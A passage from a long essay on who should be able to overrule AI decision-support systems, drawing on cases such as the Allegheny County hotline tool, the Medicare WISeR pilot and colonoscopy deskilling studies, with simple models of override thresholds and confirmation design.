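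They call an action expertly targeted if it helps the student, the adviser chose it because of something the algorithm did not know, and it helps because of that same fact. They prove that data on actions and outcomes alone can never establish all three conditions. Three of the five kinds of action were associated with worse results, probably because advisers took them when they saw a student in trouble. Recommending a timetable was associated with re-enrolment, but students who ask about next term's timetable are usually planning to come back. The test also compared students on their records at enrolment, so an adviser who was only reacting to last term's grades might pass it, even though a working alert system could use those grades too.

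After four years, students in the programme had earned an average of six more credits than the others, with marks 0.16 grade points higher, and after six years their graduation rate was 7 per cent higher. But each adviser in the programme had about 150 students, roughly half the university's usual number, and students in the comparison group had human advisers too. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of the advisers' discretion from the effect of extra attention. None of the ten other institutions in the experiment produced significant gains. Schechtman and colleagues had no record of the algorithm's scores, so they could not tell when an adviser went against one. Their study is good evidence that advisers learn things that matter, but it does not show what happens when advisers overrule a prediction.

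### When the displayed score is wrong

An older case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, does include overrides. In August 2016 the county gave its child-welfare hotline workers a tool that used government records to score each call from 1 to 20 for risk to the children. The workers decided which calls to investigate, but they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate when the tool predicted an especially high risk that a child would have to leave home. The county later discovered that a fault had miscalculated some of the tool's inputs, often as zeros, so some scores the workers saw were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reconstructs the correct scores and compares them with the workers' decisions up to December 2017.

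The workers often made the right decision despite the wrong score. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15 and the correct score was higher, they investigated almost 60 per cent of calls, compared with about 30 per cent of other calls in that range. After these investigations, the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, but only 15 per cent of the others. The workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. They investigated 66 per cent of all calls that the screen marked as needing a supervisor's approval to drop, and 57 per cent of those it marked by mistake.

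The workers could do this because they had heard the caller and could check the county's records themselves, which still had the correct information. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that both the access to information and the earlier experience helped, although they could not test either. They ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well, and many people in such jobs today have never worked without a score.

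Most of these comparisons measure the workers against what the tool would have shown if it had worked. To that extent, the workers were reproducing a sound algorithm's answer from data the algorithm also had, and Hayek had a different kind of knowledge in mind. Someone who can open the file can catch a machine's misreading of it even if she knows nothing private about the family, but she can't catch an error in the file itself that way.

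### Whose aims count

The hotline workers were closer to each case than the tool's designers, but the families, who were closer still, did not make the decision. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticizes research on human oversight for usually concentrating on the professional who uses the system. Ji argues that it matters just as much whether the person being judged can still understand, question and reshape the decision.

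The interests of the end user and the person affected can differ. One Georgia State student wanted a break from mathematics, but the adviser strongly encouraged the student to take the class anyway to keep the degree on track. The adviser may well have been right about the degree, but the student has the better claim to decide whether finishing on time is worth a miserable term.

Some disagreements with an AI system are entirely about what a person values. Suppose a man with advanced cancer can expect ten months of life with a treatment that will leave him in pain and often in hospital, or seven months at home with good pain relief. A system designed to prolong survival recommends the treatment. Even if its estimates are perfect and his oncologist agrees with them, the right choice depends on how much he values a month on the treatment compared with a month at home. If it is worth half as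 much to him, the ten months are worth five months at home, and he should choose the seven. If it is worth 0.8 as much, they are worth eight, and he should take the treatment. The options are equal at 0.7. Neither data about tumours nor the oncologist's own preferences can determine how much a month on the treatment is worth to him.

An AI system's recommendation can depend on other people's value judgments without showing them. Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence*, report that IBM's Watson for Oncology took its treatment recommendations from a few experts in each type of cancer. Those experts presumably had views about how much suffering an extra month of life justifies, but a patient could not have learned those views from the recommendation.

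The man has authority over what the months are worth to him, but not over how many there will be. If he thinks the treatment is useless because it failed his brother, the oncologist should correct him before accepting his choice. He may also be wrong about how he will feel. Ji draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that people cannot fully evaluate some experiences in advance because those experiences change them so much. But the oncologist and the software cannot evaluate the man's last months in advance either, and he is the one who will live through them.

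Ji would extend this claim well beyond medicine. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that he would have got the loan if he had paid off his credit card. Ji objects that this advice takes the goal as given, when people should also be able to ask how it became the goal. The objection is persuasive for choices about a person's own career or treatment, but it is harder to apply when the decision uses other people's money or affects their safety.

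### Deciding, refusing and asking for a review

A patient who chooses between two treatments has a power to decide. A right to refuse is narrower, since it lets her stop something but not get anything in its place. A right to human review only gets a person to look at the case, and the reviewer may reach the same result as the software. The argument from aims supports giving the man with cancer a power to decide, at least among the treatments his doctors are willing to offer. It cannot justify letting a defendant decide on his own detention, or even refuse it, because the court is also protecting other people. Nor can it justify letting a loan applicant approve his own loan, because the money is the bank's. For the defendant and the applicant, review may be the only one of these powers available, so its quality matters a great deal.

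Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, argue that the ordinary principle of informed consent gives patients the right to know that an AI system is diagnosing them, to refuse it, or to seek human review. One of their cases is tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software reads chest X-rays in places without a radiologist. They report that nobody tells patients that software has read the image, and that patients have no formal way to ask a clinician to check it.

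A right to refuse would help a patient who does not want a machine to diagnose her, but not a patient whom the software wrongly clears, who goes home with active tuberculosis and may infect her family. The second patient needs a review but has no reason to ask for one. The clinic uses the software because radiologists are scarce, so it could not easily review everyone, but it could reserve reviews for people whose symptoms contradict the result.

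### A refusal in the Medicare pilot

A pilot programme in the United States shows the value of a right to review for patients who cannot simply decide to have a treatment. It applies to Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme for people aged 65 and over and some people with disabilities. Since January 2026, doctors in six states have had to seek prior authorisation, or approval before treatment, if they want to be sure of payment for any of 13 services. Private contractors assess the requests with the help of AI. According to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, a human clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. The doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and discuss it with a reviewer, and both doctor and patient can appeal if Medicare later denies the claim.

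Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle, has a narrowed spinal canal and can barely walk 100 yards. His doctor planned a procedure to relieve the pressure, together with a steroid injection. Fu reported in *New Medicare program using AI leaves WA patients in pain* that the contractor Virtix Health refused the injection in February, which put the whole procedure in doubt. Magnuson did not know why. Fu consulted two outside specialists. One gives the injection with this procedure and the other usually doesn't, but neither considered it wasteful. Magnuson had received three refusals by August, according to *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026).

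He and his doctor had only the right to ask again. His right to refuse treatment did not help him, because he wanted the injection. He could not easily pay for it himself, since doctors who participate in Medicare may not bill patients directly for services it covers.

Accounts of who answered them conflict. Magnuson told Knowles that after the third refusal he discovered that AI, not a person, had made the decision. Virtix told Fu that its AI can only approve requests and that a board-certified physician takes part in every refusal. Knowles, however, describes the AI refusing a request and a clinician then reviewing the refusal. If the company followed the rules, Magnuson was mistaken. Even on the company's account, the physician receives only requests that the software did not approve, so she can guess the software's assessment before she opens the file. The rules also don't determine how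 long she spends on each request or how often she disagrees with the software.

Some evidence casts doubt on how well the reviews have worked. EFF, a digital-rights group that sued for the programme's records, reports that Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. Contractors receive a share of the money their refusals save, but lose it when an appeal succeeds. EFF found that poor quality scores reduce their payments by only 5 to 10 per cent. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that CMS wrote to Virtix in March about blank or incomplete decision letters and "denial patterns that raise questions". Hanson adds that CMS's letters to contractors do not establish that patients lost care they needed.

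Human review seems to have changed many results in Texas. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) cites a Washington Post analysis that put the approval rate there at 62 per cent at first and 84 per cent after human review, so 22 of every 38 requests not approved at first were approved later. Some may have failed at first only because documents were missing. But if a clinician had already checked each of the 38, as the rules require, that first check achieved little.

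Even a successful review takes time from people who are in pain. Sen. Cantwell's office, which opposes the way the pilot works, describes a man named Edgerly whose back pain kept him from leaving the house. Medicare's contractor refused his injection on 4 March, then approved it on 30 March after his provider appealed. The approval came more than seven weeks after the first application. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes an Oklahoma cattle farmer who spent ten hours on the road to get one injection because he learned of the new requirement only when he arrived for the first appointment. In a letter to the health secretary, Sen. Cantwell's office asked that a human reviewer write the explanation for every refusal. This would at least give the patient's doctor specific reasons to respond to, although a hurried reviewer could still copy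 the software's reasons.

### Self-interest, haste and recent memories

CMS has a serious argument against leaving these decisions to patients and their doctors. It accepts that most providers put patients before profit, but says that some bill Medicare for expensive treatments that may not help the patient. Knowles cites an official estimate that Medicare spent up to $5.8 billion in 2022 on services with minimal benefit. The doctor who knows most about a patient's back may also profit from treating it, and a patient in pain will find it hard to notice when a treatment isn't worthwhile, because he wants relief and trusts the person offering it.

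But the contractor also has a financial interest and has never met the patient. CMS plans to exempt doctors from most reviews if their requests consistently meet the coverage rules. This seems a better way to deal with self-interest than generally distrusting people close to the case, because it restricts the doctors who have given cause for suspicion and lets the others use what they know.

Being close to a patient helps a nurse only if the nurse has time to look at him. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more on automated advice. The hotline workers had time to open the records, and the Georgia advisers had half the usual number of students. A hospital that installs sepsis software so that it can employ fewer nurses will weaken the case for letting the remaining nurses overrule the software. The hospital can restore that case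 by giving them more time, but not by training the software's designers.

Seeing the consequences can also mislead people. A nurse who recently lost a patient to sepsis may suspect it too readily in others, while one death barely changes a model fitted to thousands of patients. As with any hunch, the hospital can ask her to point to a sign of sepsis that a colleague who wasn't there for the death could check.

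This view is hardest to defend when a lay user cannot judge the output at all. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that people would need something like a "God's eye view" to know when a system is wrong. Brown and Yamoah describe chatbots in Ghana that collect a person's symptoms by phone and advise whether to seek care, with no clinician involved. Someone who feels terrible and reads that he can stay at home has no way to tell whether the chatbot has missed something.

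He may still know a fact that would change the advice. In the sepsis example, the daughter could not have assessed the software's score, but she knew about the tablets, and the nurse knew what they meant. People with local knowledge therefore have a strong claim to be heard, and the Ghanaian user needs a way to reach a person who can interpret what he says. Their claim to the final say is weaker when they can quickly pass on what they know to someone better able to weigh it. Hayek would reply that they cannot pass on much of this knowledge, or cannot do so in time. That is true when a nurse notices how a patient looks from across the room, or when fluids are already running into the patient's arm. Then the nurse needs the authority to stop the pump until the physician arrives, and an employer who will not punish her for using it.

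## The case for domain experts

A physician arriving at the bedside usually knows less about the patient than the nurse does, but she has grounds for claiming the final say that apply to every case. She has spent years treating patients under supervision, her profession can discipline her for falling below its standards, and she can give reasons that another physician can check. She also owes the patient a duty that doesn't depend on what the hospital or the software company prefers. A judge can make a similar claim. If she detains a defendant whom the software rated low-risk, she usually has to explain why, and a higher court can reverse her.

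Two professional bodies made this case in August 2026. The American Medical Association (AMA), in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), wants physicians to remain responsible for balancing competing risks and for making decisions that fit each patient's circumstances and goals, though it does not ask that they keep every task they do now. The American College of Physicians (ACP) argues in an ethics paper that AI cannot be accountable to patients or appreciate what a particular patient values over time, according to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026). The paper also appeals to a duty of service that "puts patient care above self-interest", according to epocrates, a medical reference service.

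Both bodies speak for physicians, so they have an interest in the conclusion. But the duty matters because others involved have competing interests. The contractors in the Medicare pilot earn money from refusals, and a software company has to please the hospitals that buy its product. A physician who thinks either is wrong about her patient has a duty to object, and her profession can hold her to it. How well this protects patients depends on how strictly the profession enforces the duty, and CMS's complaint about doctors who bill for treatments of little benefit suggests that enforcement is uneven.

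### Choosing which risks to take

In October 2026 Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School argued in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that physicians must keep treatment decisions even where AI diagnoses better than they do. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), Parsons and Rodman accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some tasks, including diagnosis from written cases and health records. But trials and guidelines reflect the people researchers studied, and a real patient may have several other illnesses, live in difficult circumstances or want something the trials did not measure. "Deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine," they write, and someone has to be accountable for that decision.

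Suppose a lorry driver has diabetes, and an AI system recommends insulin because it would lower his blood sugar the most. Insulin can also push blood sugar dangerously low, which could kill him and others if it happened while he was driving. His physician prescribes a weaker drug that rarely has this effect. She may agree with every estimate the system made, but she accepts a smaller benefit because this patient has more to lose from low blood sugar.

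She can be right about this even if the system is more accurate than she is. Medical Economics reports that language models have outperformed physicians at recommending treatments as well as at diagnosis. That would defeat the claim that doctors should decide because they know best, but Parsons and Rodman deny that there is one correct way to manage a patient's care. In terms of the rule for overriding, their argument gives the physician authority over the threshold for treatment but not over the odds. If she withholds insulin because she doubts that the man has diabetes, and the system diagnoses better than she does, their argument doesn't support her decision.

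Parsons and Rodman also argue that a physician weighs the options differently from a system with nothing to lose, because she will have to answer for the result and may have to face the patient again. But having something to lose can also distort a decision. For *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance*, Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou (2024) interviewed eight obstetricians and five midwives in England about a planned AI system for interpreting the baby's heartbeat during labour. Participants said that fear of litigation contributes to their caution, and one obstetrician said, "I don't want low risk, I want none."

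A physician's stake in the outcome helps patients only to the extent that her losses resemble theirs. At the invented hospital, treatment for sepsis is justified when a patient's risk is above 20 per cent. If the physician expects a missed case to hurt her personally 19 times as much as a needless treatment, she will treat anyone whose risk is above 1/20, or 5 per cent. That includes patients whose risk is 10 per cent, although on average the treatment does them more harm than good.

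It can also push her towards accepting the software's output. In an example from BMJ Future Health (2026), an endocrinologist examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may receive unnecessary and even harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she may be liable if the lump turns out to be cancer.

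Parsons and Rodman point out that patients live with the consequences, and they want doctors to make hard choices with them. Much of the authority they defend therefore belongs to the patient, as it did for the man with advanced cancer. The physician's claim is strongest when the patient cannot choose, for instance because he is unconscious. They also hold that a physician owns a decision only if she still reasons about it, so a physician who approves recommendations too quickly to think them through cannot use their argument to claim the final say.

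### What cardiologists, patients and students said

In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 cardiology doctors and 20 patients in the Netherlands about ARGUS. ARGUS uses routine health records to rule out disease of the heart's arteries in people with chest complaints. The interviews took place in 2020 and 2021, before the system was in use, so participants described what they expected to want.

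Ten of the doctors and 11 of the patients thought that the healthcare professional should remain fully responsible for the decision. Five doctors and nine patients wanted a professional to always check the system's output and be able to overrule it. Only two doctors and three patients said that a physician's trained gut feeling was enough to overrule it. Participants raised these points in open conversation, so those who didn't mention a point did not necessarily disagree with it. One doctor said that the cardiologist would no longer be responsible if strict rules dictated one action for a score above 6 and another for a score below it.

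Four doctors stressed that they should accommodate patients' needs, even if that meant ordering extra tests to calm patients' fears. This fits Parsons and Rodman's argument well, because a doctor who orders a scan to reassure a patient need not think that ARGUS has misjudged the risk.

Less reassuringly, some cardiologists said they would rely on the system if it confirmed their own intuition, or would not need it when they were already certain. Drogt and colleagues warn that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes, can be as dangerous as automation bias. They cite research in which physicians often saw coronary disease as mainly a male condition. One woman they interviewed had received about five different diagnoses and spent three separate weeks in hospital. The designers of ARGUS took sex differences into account, but three of the 11 doctors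 were not convinced that this was necessary. A cardiologist who feels certain that a woman's pain is unrelated to her heart may be making a mistake that the system could correct.

*German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine* (McLennan, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) reports an October 2019 survey of 844 new medical students in Munich. The students were asked what should happen when a physician's judgement about treatment conflicts with that of a well-tested and accurate algorithm. Of those who answered, 82.5 per cent agreed that the physician's judgement should prevail, 8.4 per cent that the algorithm's should, and 30.5 per cent that the patient should choose between them. (Students could agree with more than one option.) Their median age was 19, and nearly two-thirds did not feel well informed about AI in medicine. The survey is now mainly a historical record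 of how much newcomers trusted physicians before language models could match doctors at diagnosis.

### Whether AI can be an epistemic authority

An epistemic authority is a source that one should believe without checking its reasons. Many patients treat a radiologist this way because they can't read the scan themselves. In *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025) describe a demanding version of the idea from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, in which someone who recognises an authority should adopt its belief and dismiss any contrary belief of her own. Kerasidou and Kerasidou also report that Bjerring and Busch think doctors are obliged to treat AI as an epistemic authority on tasks where it outperforms them.

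If the nurse treated the software as an authority in Zagzebski's sense, she would have to set aside her belief that the steroid tablets explain the white-cell count, even though the software never had the evidence about the tablets.

Kerasidou and Kerasidou reject AI's authority for a different reason. They follow the philosopher Dylan Popowicz, who holds that authority belongs to a practice rather than a person. On this view, a doctor is an authority because she knows how to carry out a kind of inquiry that is good at reaching the truth, and she can help a patient see what counts as a good reason. Kerasidou and Kerasidou argue that medicine tests hypotheses to find causes, whereas machine learning finds correlations without a theory of why they hold. They conclude that as long as medicine seeks causes, AI should be a tool under the authority of medical practice. They allow that medicine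 might one day aim only to predict well, but they regard this as a major change that needs its own justification.

The case for domain experts is more convincing for treatment than for diagnosis. Patients who receive the strongest antibiotics may die more often than other patients, because doctors give those drugs to the sickest people. A system that had learned only this correlation could predict deaths accurately, but a hospital that withheld the drugs for that reason would kill people. Choosing a treatment requires knowing what it would change, and randomised trials are the usual way to find out. Diagnosing sepsis, however, requires only that a high score from the system reliably goes with sepsis in similar patients.

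By Popowicz's own standard, authority comes from a good method of reaching the truth, so an AI system that a hospital has tested thoroughly on its own patients could also have authority on a narrow question, such as whether a scan contains a tumour. Evidence-based medicine already ranks a trial that shows a drug works above an explanation of how it ought to work, so London's comparison with aspirin and lithium applies here too.

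### Knowing the field and knowing the system

Physicians learn about sepsis in training, but not how a particular piece of sepsis software fails. In *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, Schuitmaker, Drogt and colleagues (2025) reviewed 58 articles on what physicians need to know to work with AI, from searches that ended in September 2023. Many of the articles call for physicians who can evaluate a system's output and detect its errors. The articles differ on how well physicians must understand the technology, offer few concrete recommendations, and show no consensus on who should be in charge of the training.

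Handling disagreements with AI is a separate skill, because an algorithm cannot explain its reasoning as a colleague can. The articles do not make clear how much weight a physician should give an algorithm's output, although some recommend training in handling such conflicts. General instruction about AI is unlikely to be enough, since *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy.

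Most authors in the review nevertheless expected physicians to keep their authority and remain responsible. The reasons Schuitmaker and colleagues found for this view are weak. They include physicians' desire to stay in control, and the concerns that physicians would lose professional autonomy if they did not make the final decision and would enjoy the job less. A patient has no reason to care about any of these unless it affects her treatment, and the argument from a duty to the patient is much better.

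Checking a system also takes time. Many authors hope that AI will give physicians more time to talk to patients, but Schuitmaker and colleagues point out that it could create more work if physicians have to verify every output. If a hospital relies on expert oversight but gives each expert only thirty seconds per case, it gets little benefit from their expertise.

The cardiologist who looks at a low ARGUS score needs to know that heart disease can present differently in women, which her medical training teaches her. She also needs to know how many women's records the designers used and how often the system missed disease in women, which she can learn only from someone who has tested the system. Some authors in the review propose adding digital specialists to medical teams, which would help with this but would also involve another expert in the decision.

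### When nurse, generalist and specialist disagree

Letting the expert decide doesn't settle much if several experts disagree. The obstetricians and midwives whom Dlugatch and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as the authorities in the clinic and as responsible for good care. One midwife stressed that a midwife who sees the same woman over time may notice when something about her is slightly different. An obstetrician wanted the system to combine the heartbeat with the rest of the clinical picture. The two could easily disagree about a caesarean given the same risk score.

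The American Medical Association wants physicians to help define which responsibilities should stay with physicians and which other staff, patients or technology can take on. Physicians know a lot about what can go wrong, but here they are judging their own claim to authority. Beebe, an oncology nurse in Sacramento, knew why her patient's leukaemia made the sepsis alert misleading, but she still needed a physician's approval to depart from the protocol.

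AI may also shift work from specialists to generalists. Five of the 11 doctors in the ARGUS interviews expected other professionals, such as general practitioners, to take over some of the cardiologist's work with the system's help. One said that operating it did not require a cardiologist. But a general practitioner who uses ARGUS because she lacks a cardiologist's training is poorly qualified to overrule it on a point of cardiology, though she may still have good grounds to overrule it if, for example, she has known the patient for twenty years.

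Asking who knows most about the point in dispute is more useful than asking who ranks highest. In the case of the woman with asthma, the nurse knows about the tablets, and the emergency physician knows that steroids raise the white-cell count. A blood specialist might add that steroids seldom release many immature white cells, whereas a serious infection often does. If the laboratory finds many immature cells, the specialist has good reason to let the warning stand, even though he has never met the patient. If the dispute is about whether she took the tablets, his training is irrelevant and the nurse should have the final say.

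Staff won't always have time to work out what kind of dispute they have, so the hospital needs a default decision-maker. This will often be a physician, because the law restricts who may prescribe drugs. The hospital could choose by seniority instead, but it would need evidence that experienced people make better overrides. Researchers have studied this question among judges.

### Whether experts keep their skills

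A physician's second opinion is less valuable if she can no longer form it without the AI software. The AMA wants the next generation of physicians to preserve independent expertise, and the ACP warns that overreliance on AI could erode diagnostic skills, particularly among trainees. Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for polyps, small growths on the lining of the bowel. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected polyps on the screen during the examination.

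Sánchez discusses a study of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 endoscopists at four centres in Poland performed without AI. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent before the centres introduced AI to 22.4 per cent afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31 per cent lower.

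The result is worrying, but the study compared two periods without a control group, so changes in the patients or workload could explain some of the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, urged caution about blaming AI alone.

A later trial in Norway found no clear loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

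| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it. Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases. Six doctors found polyps less often at the end than at the start, five found them more often, and two found them about as often.

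The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations during the second period, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real loss. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, which is nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For the inexperienced group, that phase also came about 17 months after the first, so ordinary learning may have hidden some loss. AI might even help people who are still in training. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later performance after training with AI, but it covers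 only six endoscopists.

If the loss is real, it affects some overrides more than others. When the software marks a harmless fold as a polyp, the doctor can look closely at the spot and dismiss the mark. When the software marks nothing, she can overrule it only by finding the polyp herself, and the Polish study suggests that this ability may be fading. Parsons and Rodman's argument would still hold, because a doctor who has become worse at spotting polyps can still judge whether a frail man of 88 should have one removed. But she would have a much weaker claim to know better than the software whether a polyp is there.

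A hospital could try to protect the skill by switching the software off for some examinations and recording what each doctor finds. At the Norwegian rates, inexperienced doctors would find a polyp in about eight fewer patients out of every hundred without it. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so switching it off might do their patients little harm.

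## The case for system designers

Some rules have to be set before any patient arrives, such as switching the software off for some colonoscopies so that doctors stay in practice. The people who built a system have a good claim to set these rules because they know which records they trained it on, which patients they tested it on and how often it was wrong. They can also recognise failures that look like bad luck from inside one hospital. Suppose a sepsis model misses one patient a year at each of 200 hospitals, always because a certain brand of blood-pressure monitor sends it blank readings. A nurse would see only one miss, but if the hospitals reported their misses, the company could look for what all 200 had in common.

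Designers also have more time to weigh the tradeoffs. A company can spend months consulting physicians and patients and studying old records to decide how many false alarms are acceptable for each additional case detected, while a physician on a night shift has only a few minutes.

But the company learns none of this woman's circumstances, such as her asthma or her tablets, from these arguments. Designers therefore usually claim authority over the rules for overriding, and seldom over a particular case. Shneiderman (2022), in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, describes a similar division in aviation. Automatic systems adjust the engines every millisecond, pilots control the aircraft from minute to minute, and airline managers decide on maintenance from week to week. The division disappears when a rule leaves the user nothing to decide. For example, a designer who builds a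 pump that will not run above a certain rate has made the decision for every patient who needs more.

### Preventing errors before anyone has to catch them

The business ethicist Michael Santoro argues in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?* that safety depends much more on design than on last-minute intervention, which is often too slow and inconsistent. The person who intervenes may also have the same biases and gaps in knowledge that the system was meant to correct.

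One of his examples is police dispatch software that sends too many officers to minority neighbourhoods. Dispatchers could overrule its recommendations one at a time, but the fault lies in the training data and in what the designers chose to count as risk, so the next recommendation will have the same bias. Each override also affects other streets, because a patrol car sent to one is unavailable to another. Likewise, a physician who moves her own patient up the queue for a scanner delays patients she has never met, while whoever designs the queue can consider every patient in it.

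Santoro would also build much of what people on the spot know into the system. Counter-terrorism software does not flag a white van, because white vans are so common, but an officer may notice that one is circling a station at an odd hour. Santoro argues that if such cues are regular enough to guide the officer, designers can and should put them into the model.

This works well for cues that recur. The sepsis company could add a field for recent steroid use, and the software would then account for it in every patient. Meehl's broken leg was too rare to appear in the data, so this approach handles it poorly, as it does the case of the Georgia State student whose father had pushed them into college. Santoro also calls the trade-offs in such systems policy choices that need democratic accountability. His argument supports making those choices in advance, but not leaving them to a company's engineers.

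### From a threshold to a locked control

The mildest way for a designer to influence overrides is to choose the threshold for a warning. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. With a low threshold, the software flags 45 of them and 300 patients who are well. With a high threshold, it flags 35 with sepsis and 80 who are well. If staff treat everyone it flags, the low threshold catches ten more cases but leads to 220 more needless treatments, so it is better only if a missed case does more than 22 times as much harm as a needless treatment. A hospital that puts the ratio at four should choose the high threshold. Designers can supply the counts, but the ratio is a judgement about harm to patients, and knowing the software gives them no special authority to make it.

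Designers can also make the software withhold its output outside the range in which they tested it. If the company tested its model only on adults, a score for a six-year-old would look as precise as any other, and the nurse could not tell that the model had not been tested on children. Without a score, she has nothing to override and uses ordinary methods instead. The company has a very strong claim to make this decision because it knows what it tested.

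A stronger measure is to require confirmation. The user keeps the choice but has to click again, write down a reason or get a colleague's approval, as the hotline workers in Allegheny County had to when they wanted to drop a high-risk call. Designers can add a similar step before the system itself acts. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents for which users write custom rules, with a separate check before an agent acts.

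Finally, designers can limit the override or remove it. They might cap how often each person may use it, as researchers have done in a trial, or they might lock the control, although EU law restricts this for providers of high-risk systems. Whether a lock is better than a confirmation depends on how people respond to the confirmation. Suppose hospital staff enter a dose above an infusion pump's limit 1,000 times a year. In 990 cases someone has mistyped the dose, and in ten the patient needs that much. Giving a mistyped dose does one unit of harm, and blocking a necessary dose does 50.

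| Design of the pump | Harm from mistyped doses | Harm from blocked doses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 990 | 0 | 990 |
| Locked limit | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Confirmation that catches 95% of slips | about 50 | 0 | about 50 |
| Confirmation that catches 40% of slips | 594 | 0 | 594 |

Confirmation is ten times better than the lock when staff are attentive, but the lock is better when they are so used to the message that they click through it most of the time. So a designer can't choose between them without knowing how staff behave on the ward.

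### When advice becomes a default

Even a system that leaves the user completely free to decide can make some decisions harder than others. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a person who treats a recommendation as the default. If she departs from it and is wrong, she suffers a loss beyond the harm itself, which might be an audit, public blame, or self-blame. A judge who releases a defendant against the software's advice may suffer this loss if the defendant commits another crime.

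In the hospital's terms, the extra loss changes the risk above which the physician treats. With no recommendation, she uses the threshold from the rule for overriding. With a recommendation, she uses one of these:

threshold after "treat" = needless treatment / (needless treatment + miss + extra loss)

threshold after "wait" = (needless treatment + extra loss) / (needless treatment + miss + extra loss)

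The extra loss can differ between the two cases. Suppose again that a needless treatment is a loss of 1 and a miss is a loss of 4, so the right threshold is 20 per cent. If the physician expects an extra loss of 7 for wrongly ignoring "treat", her threshold falls to 1/12, or about 8 per cent. If she expects an extra loss of 2 for wrongly ignoring "wait", it rises to 3/7, or about 43 per cent. She would treat the woman with asthma, whose risk was about 10 per cent once the nurse had heard about the tablets, and would leave the man with mottled skin untreated at 34 per cent. Both decisions are wrong by the hospital's standard. She has understood the evidence in both cases, but the nurse's observations no longer change what she does.

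McLaughlin and Spiess suggest two remedies. If people are reluctant to overrule a cautious recommendation, the designer should have the algorithm give it less often. Or the designer can have the algorithm withhold recommendations when its predictions are least certain, which leaves people free to use what they know.

Their simplest example shows how much this can help. The person receives one number between 0 and 1, and the algorithm receives another. All values are equally likely, and the bad outcome occurs exactly when the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The table applies the costs above to this example. The algorithm recommends caution when its number is high. In the last row, it makes no recommendation when its number is in the middle third.

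| What the algorithm does | Average loss, no extra cost for departing | Average loss, with the extra costs |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no advice | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Always recommends one action | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Stays silent in the middle third | 0.13 | 0.15 |

Advice helps considerably here even when people follow it too closely. Silence improves the result in both columns, partly because the person can infer from it that the algorithm's number is neither high nor low. It helps more when departing from the advice carries a penalty, reducing the loss by 0.09 instead of 0.07. This assumes that people know what the silence means. At the invented hospital, a nurse who sees no warning would probably take that to mean low risk, so the company would have to display "no recommendation" as a separate message.

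McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, point out that designers usually build an algorithm as if its recommendations would take effect directly. In practice, a manager who is sure about a job applicant will ignore the advice. The quality of the advice matters only when the manager would follow it, so the designer should concentrate on those cases.

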